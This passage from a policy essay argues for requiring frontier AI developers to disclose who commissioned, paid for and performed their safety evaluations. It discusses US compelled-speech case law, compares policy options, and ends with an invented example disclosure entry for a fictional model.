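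The premise about judgement and conduct therefore holds only in a weaker form. Disclosure can help specialists and regulators find bias, but there is little reason to expect ordinary readers to correct for it accurately, and some evaluators may become more biased after disclosing a tie.

### Security, secrets and paperwork

Security is the most serious reason for limiting what developers publish about biological tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives the developers' view of where the limits should be. It recommends publishing information including the research question, general method, main findings and limitations. It would limit detailed threat models to trusted experts, and specific model weaknesses to those who need to know.

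None of the three tiers in the Frontier Model Forum's list of sensitive information mentions who paid for or performed the evaluation, so the developers' own list gives no reason to hide either. There is a case for withholding the names of individual scientists who work with dangerous knowledge, but a regulator could hold those names while the organisation's name was made public. The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Those are the cases in which readers most need to know about ties between the evaluator and the developer.

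Trade secrets are a limited obstacle to requiring disclosure, because an entry on who commissioned a test needn't describe how the model works. The fee and the existence of an unreleased model may be commercially sensitive, so the law could require the fee to be stated as a share of the evaluator's income and delay publication until the model's release. For more detailed information, Kalkar and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and secure rooms where evaluators can read documents but not copy them. They add that such protections shouldn't let a company suppress important findings.

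The paperwork looks manageable for a company with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The 75 system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* cited about seven evaluations each. If each disclosure entry took four hours, a typical card would need 28 hours. If covering unpublished tests meant ten times as many entries, the work would take one person about seven weeks.

The burden would be heavier for a five-person evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would let small organisations use detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department, and ISED thinks disclosure should be proportionate to the risk of the system. The simplest solution is for the developer to file the entry and the evaluator to confirm only the parts about itself.

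A duty to disclose might also discourage developers from inviting outsiders at all. METR and Redwood Research have already described how the risk of deterring future invitations influenced their report on the Hugging Face attack. A law that covered only outside assessments would discourage invitations even more, since a developer could avoid the paperwork by testing everything itself. Including internal assessments would remove that advantage, and a developer that used no outsiders would have to publish that it did every assessment itself.

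### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The Supreme Court set the most lenient test for disclosure requirements in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. Under the test, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

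Who paid an evaluator, and on what terms, is very close to that kind of information. But the lenient test applies to commercial speech, and a developer could argue that a system card is a scientific document rather than an advertisement.

In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these reports weren't commercial speech and that they made companies take positions on controversial questions. It applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass, and found that the requirement would probably fail. California later agreed not to enforce it. A few weeks before the X Corp. ruling, in NetChoice v. Bonta, the same court had objected to a rule that made online businesses give the state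 their opinion of how their services might harm children.

These decisions threaten laws that make developers judge how dangerous their models are more than they threaten a duty to disclose who paid for an assessment. That duty would be safest if it required names, dates, amounts and job histories, and left readers to judge whether words such as "independent" apply. A federal court in Washington made a similar distinction in a case about minerals from war zones. It rejected a requirement that companies describe certain products as not found to be "conflict free", but left other reporting requirements in place.

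In an early challenge to an AI transparency law, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a requirement to publish summaries of the data used to train AI models. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That decision didn't settle the case, and training data is more plausibly a trade secret than an evaluator's name.

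A legislature could make a disclosure requirement easier to defend in court by linking it to developers' own claims. A company that advertises an expert's approval without mentioning the fee resembles the lawyer in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel, whose advertisement didn't mention that clients who lost could owe court costs. A requirement to list unpublished assessments is harder to defend this way, because the developer may have made no claim about them. The state would have to argue that the developer's published claims are misleading without the missing results.

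Federal law may still override a state law that survives in court. Kalkar and colleagues describe a federal discussion draft that would override some state AI laws and require licensed outside bodies to audit frontier models twice a year.

### Three policies compared

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. One reason may be that disclosure lets everyone keep the arrangement that caused the conflict. Don Moore, who worked on the coin-jar experiments, says of conflicts of interest in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that "we really ought to look more at eliminating them and not just disclosing them".

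| | Voluntary disclosure | Disclosure duty | Duty with limits on who may pay or choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what readers learn | Developer and evaluator | Legislature | Legislature |
| Unfavourable assessments | The developer can leave them out | Listed, if the duty covers unpublished work | Listed, on the same condition |
| Evaluator's reason to please the developer | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged, but visible | Weaker |
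| Main cost | Readers can't interpret silence | Paperwork and lawsuits | Fewer eligible evaluators and a new public body |
| Most relevant evidence | Few evaluation reports explained selection or payment | Mixed experiments on readers, and useful records in medicine | Gujarat, where several changes together made audits more accurate |

Voluntary disclosure is the least burdensome option and lets evaluators experiment with formats. But it works best for organisations that want to be open, and those are probably not the ones readers most need to worry about.

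Limits on developers paying or choosing their evaluators address conflicts of interest more directly than disclosure does, but they are hard to apply to every assessment. A developer may run hundreds of tests while building a model, and a public body couldn't assign an evaluator to each. Strict limits could also exclude everyone qualified to do a specialised assessment.

A reasonable policy would require disclosure for all assessments of severe risk but apply the limits only to those with the greatest consequences. For example, if a developer wanted to justify removing a safeguard with a test showing that its model was harmless, someone else would choose the evaluator. The disclosed records would also help a legislature decide whether to extend the limits. If the same evaluator kept clearing a developer's models while other evaluators raised concerns, officials would have a specific reason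 to intervene.

### What a duty would have to specify

The developer should file the list because only the developer knows every assessment it has commissioned. The evaluator should separately confirm its payment, its access and its staff's ties to the developer, since the developer may not know that one of the scorers owns shares in it. The state laws' definition of a large frontier developer would be a convenient starting point for deciding which companies must report.

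A disclosure requirement has to cover internal and unpublished assessments, or the list will show only what the developer wanted readers to see. Defining an assessment is difficult because engineers test models constantly. The requirement could cover any test that informs a decision about release, safeguards or a danger threshold, along with every run of the same test on the same model. The developer would register each test before running it, as drug companies do with trials, and the entry would stay confidential until the model's release. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar plan for outside assessments, with the question, model version and methods recorded in advance and any later change explained. A regulator could keep the entries for models that a developer never releases.

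The entry should list any payment, including free model use and computing credit, and when it is due. It should also describe what the payer did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for reporting medical trials, asks for a description of the funder's role in the trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting. One of its examples names the drug company employees who worked on the analysis and drafted the manuscript. An AI entry could use the same four headings and add how many days of access the evaluator had, which version it tested and what the developer withheld.

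For personal ties, the entry could give each person's role without naming them, as *Audit Cards* suggests when privacy is a concern. Readers would learn most of what they need from a line such as "One of the two scorers worked for the developer until last year." Disclosure alone isn't enough for shareholdings. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold equity in it.

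The look-back period should be long enough to include a previous job. The journal PNAS uses 48 months, and FINRA uses two years for banks' business relationships. AI developers release models so often that two years would cover many contracts, but loyalty to a former employer may last longer. A sensible compromise would be four years for jobs and shares and two years for other business. The disclosure should also cover job offers and contracts under discussion.

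Developers should be able to redact dangerous details and real trade secrets, provided they mark each cut, give a general reason and state whether the evaluator agreed. The identities of the commissioner, payer and evaluating organisation should stay visible except in rare national security cases. The developer could delay an entry that would reveal an unfixed weakness. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such information might be shared more widely once the weakness is fixed or after a set period, such as 12 months.

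Someone also has to check the entries. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* examined 283 authors of studies on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease and found that 116 had received relevant payments. Almost a quarter of the 116 made incomplete declarations, with 12 disclosing only some of their payments and 15 disclosing none. Checks like this need a second record to compare with the declarations. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) used payments that seven drug companies had made public. For AI, an auditor such as the one Illinois will require could compare the developer's accounts with the evaluator's statement, and the developer's computing records with its list of tests.

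Penalties should distinguish mistakes from concealment. A regulator could give a developer 30 days to correct an honest error, then charge a daily fine until it is fixed. For deliberately hiding an assessment, the fine should be a percentage of revenue, since a million-dollar fine would mean little to these companies. Evaluators should face a penalty only for statements they knew to be false.

### An invented entry

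The following entry is invented, as are the developer Northfield, the model Larch-2 and the evaluator Calder Laboratory.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can Larch-2 solve practical problems in virology experiments? |
| Threshold | Extra safeguards if the average score is 70% or more; registered on 3 March, before the first run |
| Commissioner and payer | Northfield |
| Evaluator | Calder Laboratory, chosen by Northfield from three candidates |
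| Payment | Flat fee, due on delivery whether or not Northfield releases the model |
| Dependence | Northfield provided 35% of Calder's income over the past two years; Calder is bidding to test the next model |
| Northfield's role | Wrote 60 of the 200 questions; took no part in scoring; requested five changes to the report, of which Calder accepted three |
| Access | Six working days with a version made two weeks before the final one, without safety filters |
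| Personal ties | One of the two scorers worked for Northfield until 19 months ago; nobody on the team holds its shares |
| Results | Five runs: 62%, 64%, 66%, 67% and 71%; average 66% |
| Other assessments of the same question | One internal, average 68%; one by another evaluator, ended by Northfield after two days with no result |
| Redactions | The text of the questions, for public safety; Calder agreed |

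Without this entry, readers of the system card might learn only that an outside laboratory had scored Larch-2 at 66%, below the threshold. The entry also shows that one run exceeded the threshold and lets readers calculate the uncertainty. If the runs' errors are independent and roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 62% to 70%, so the model may well be at the threshold. Readers would also want to know how the score changed without Northfield's 60 questions, and whether the scorer who used to work there had marked the borderline answers. The assessment that ended after two days is the most obvious thing for a regulator to ask about.

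The entry doesn't show whether Calder's hope of another contract affected its judgement, or what the other evaluator would have found. Northfield may have ended that assessment because of a scheduling problem or because the early answers looked bad. A reader also can't tell whether the two teams had friends in common, whether someone made an informal request by telephone, or whether the final version of Larch-2 would have scored higher.
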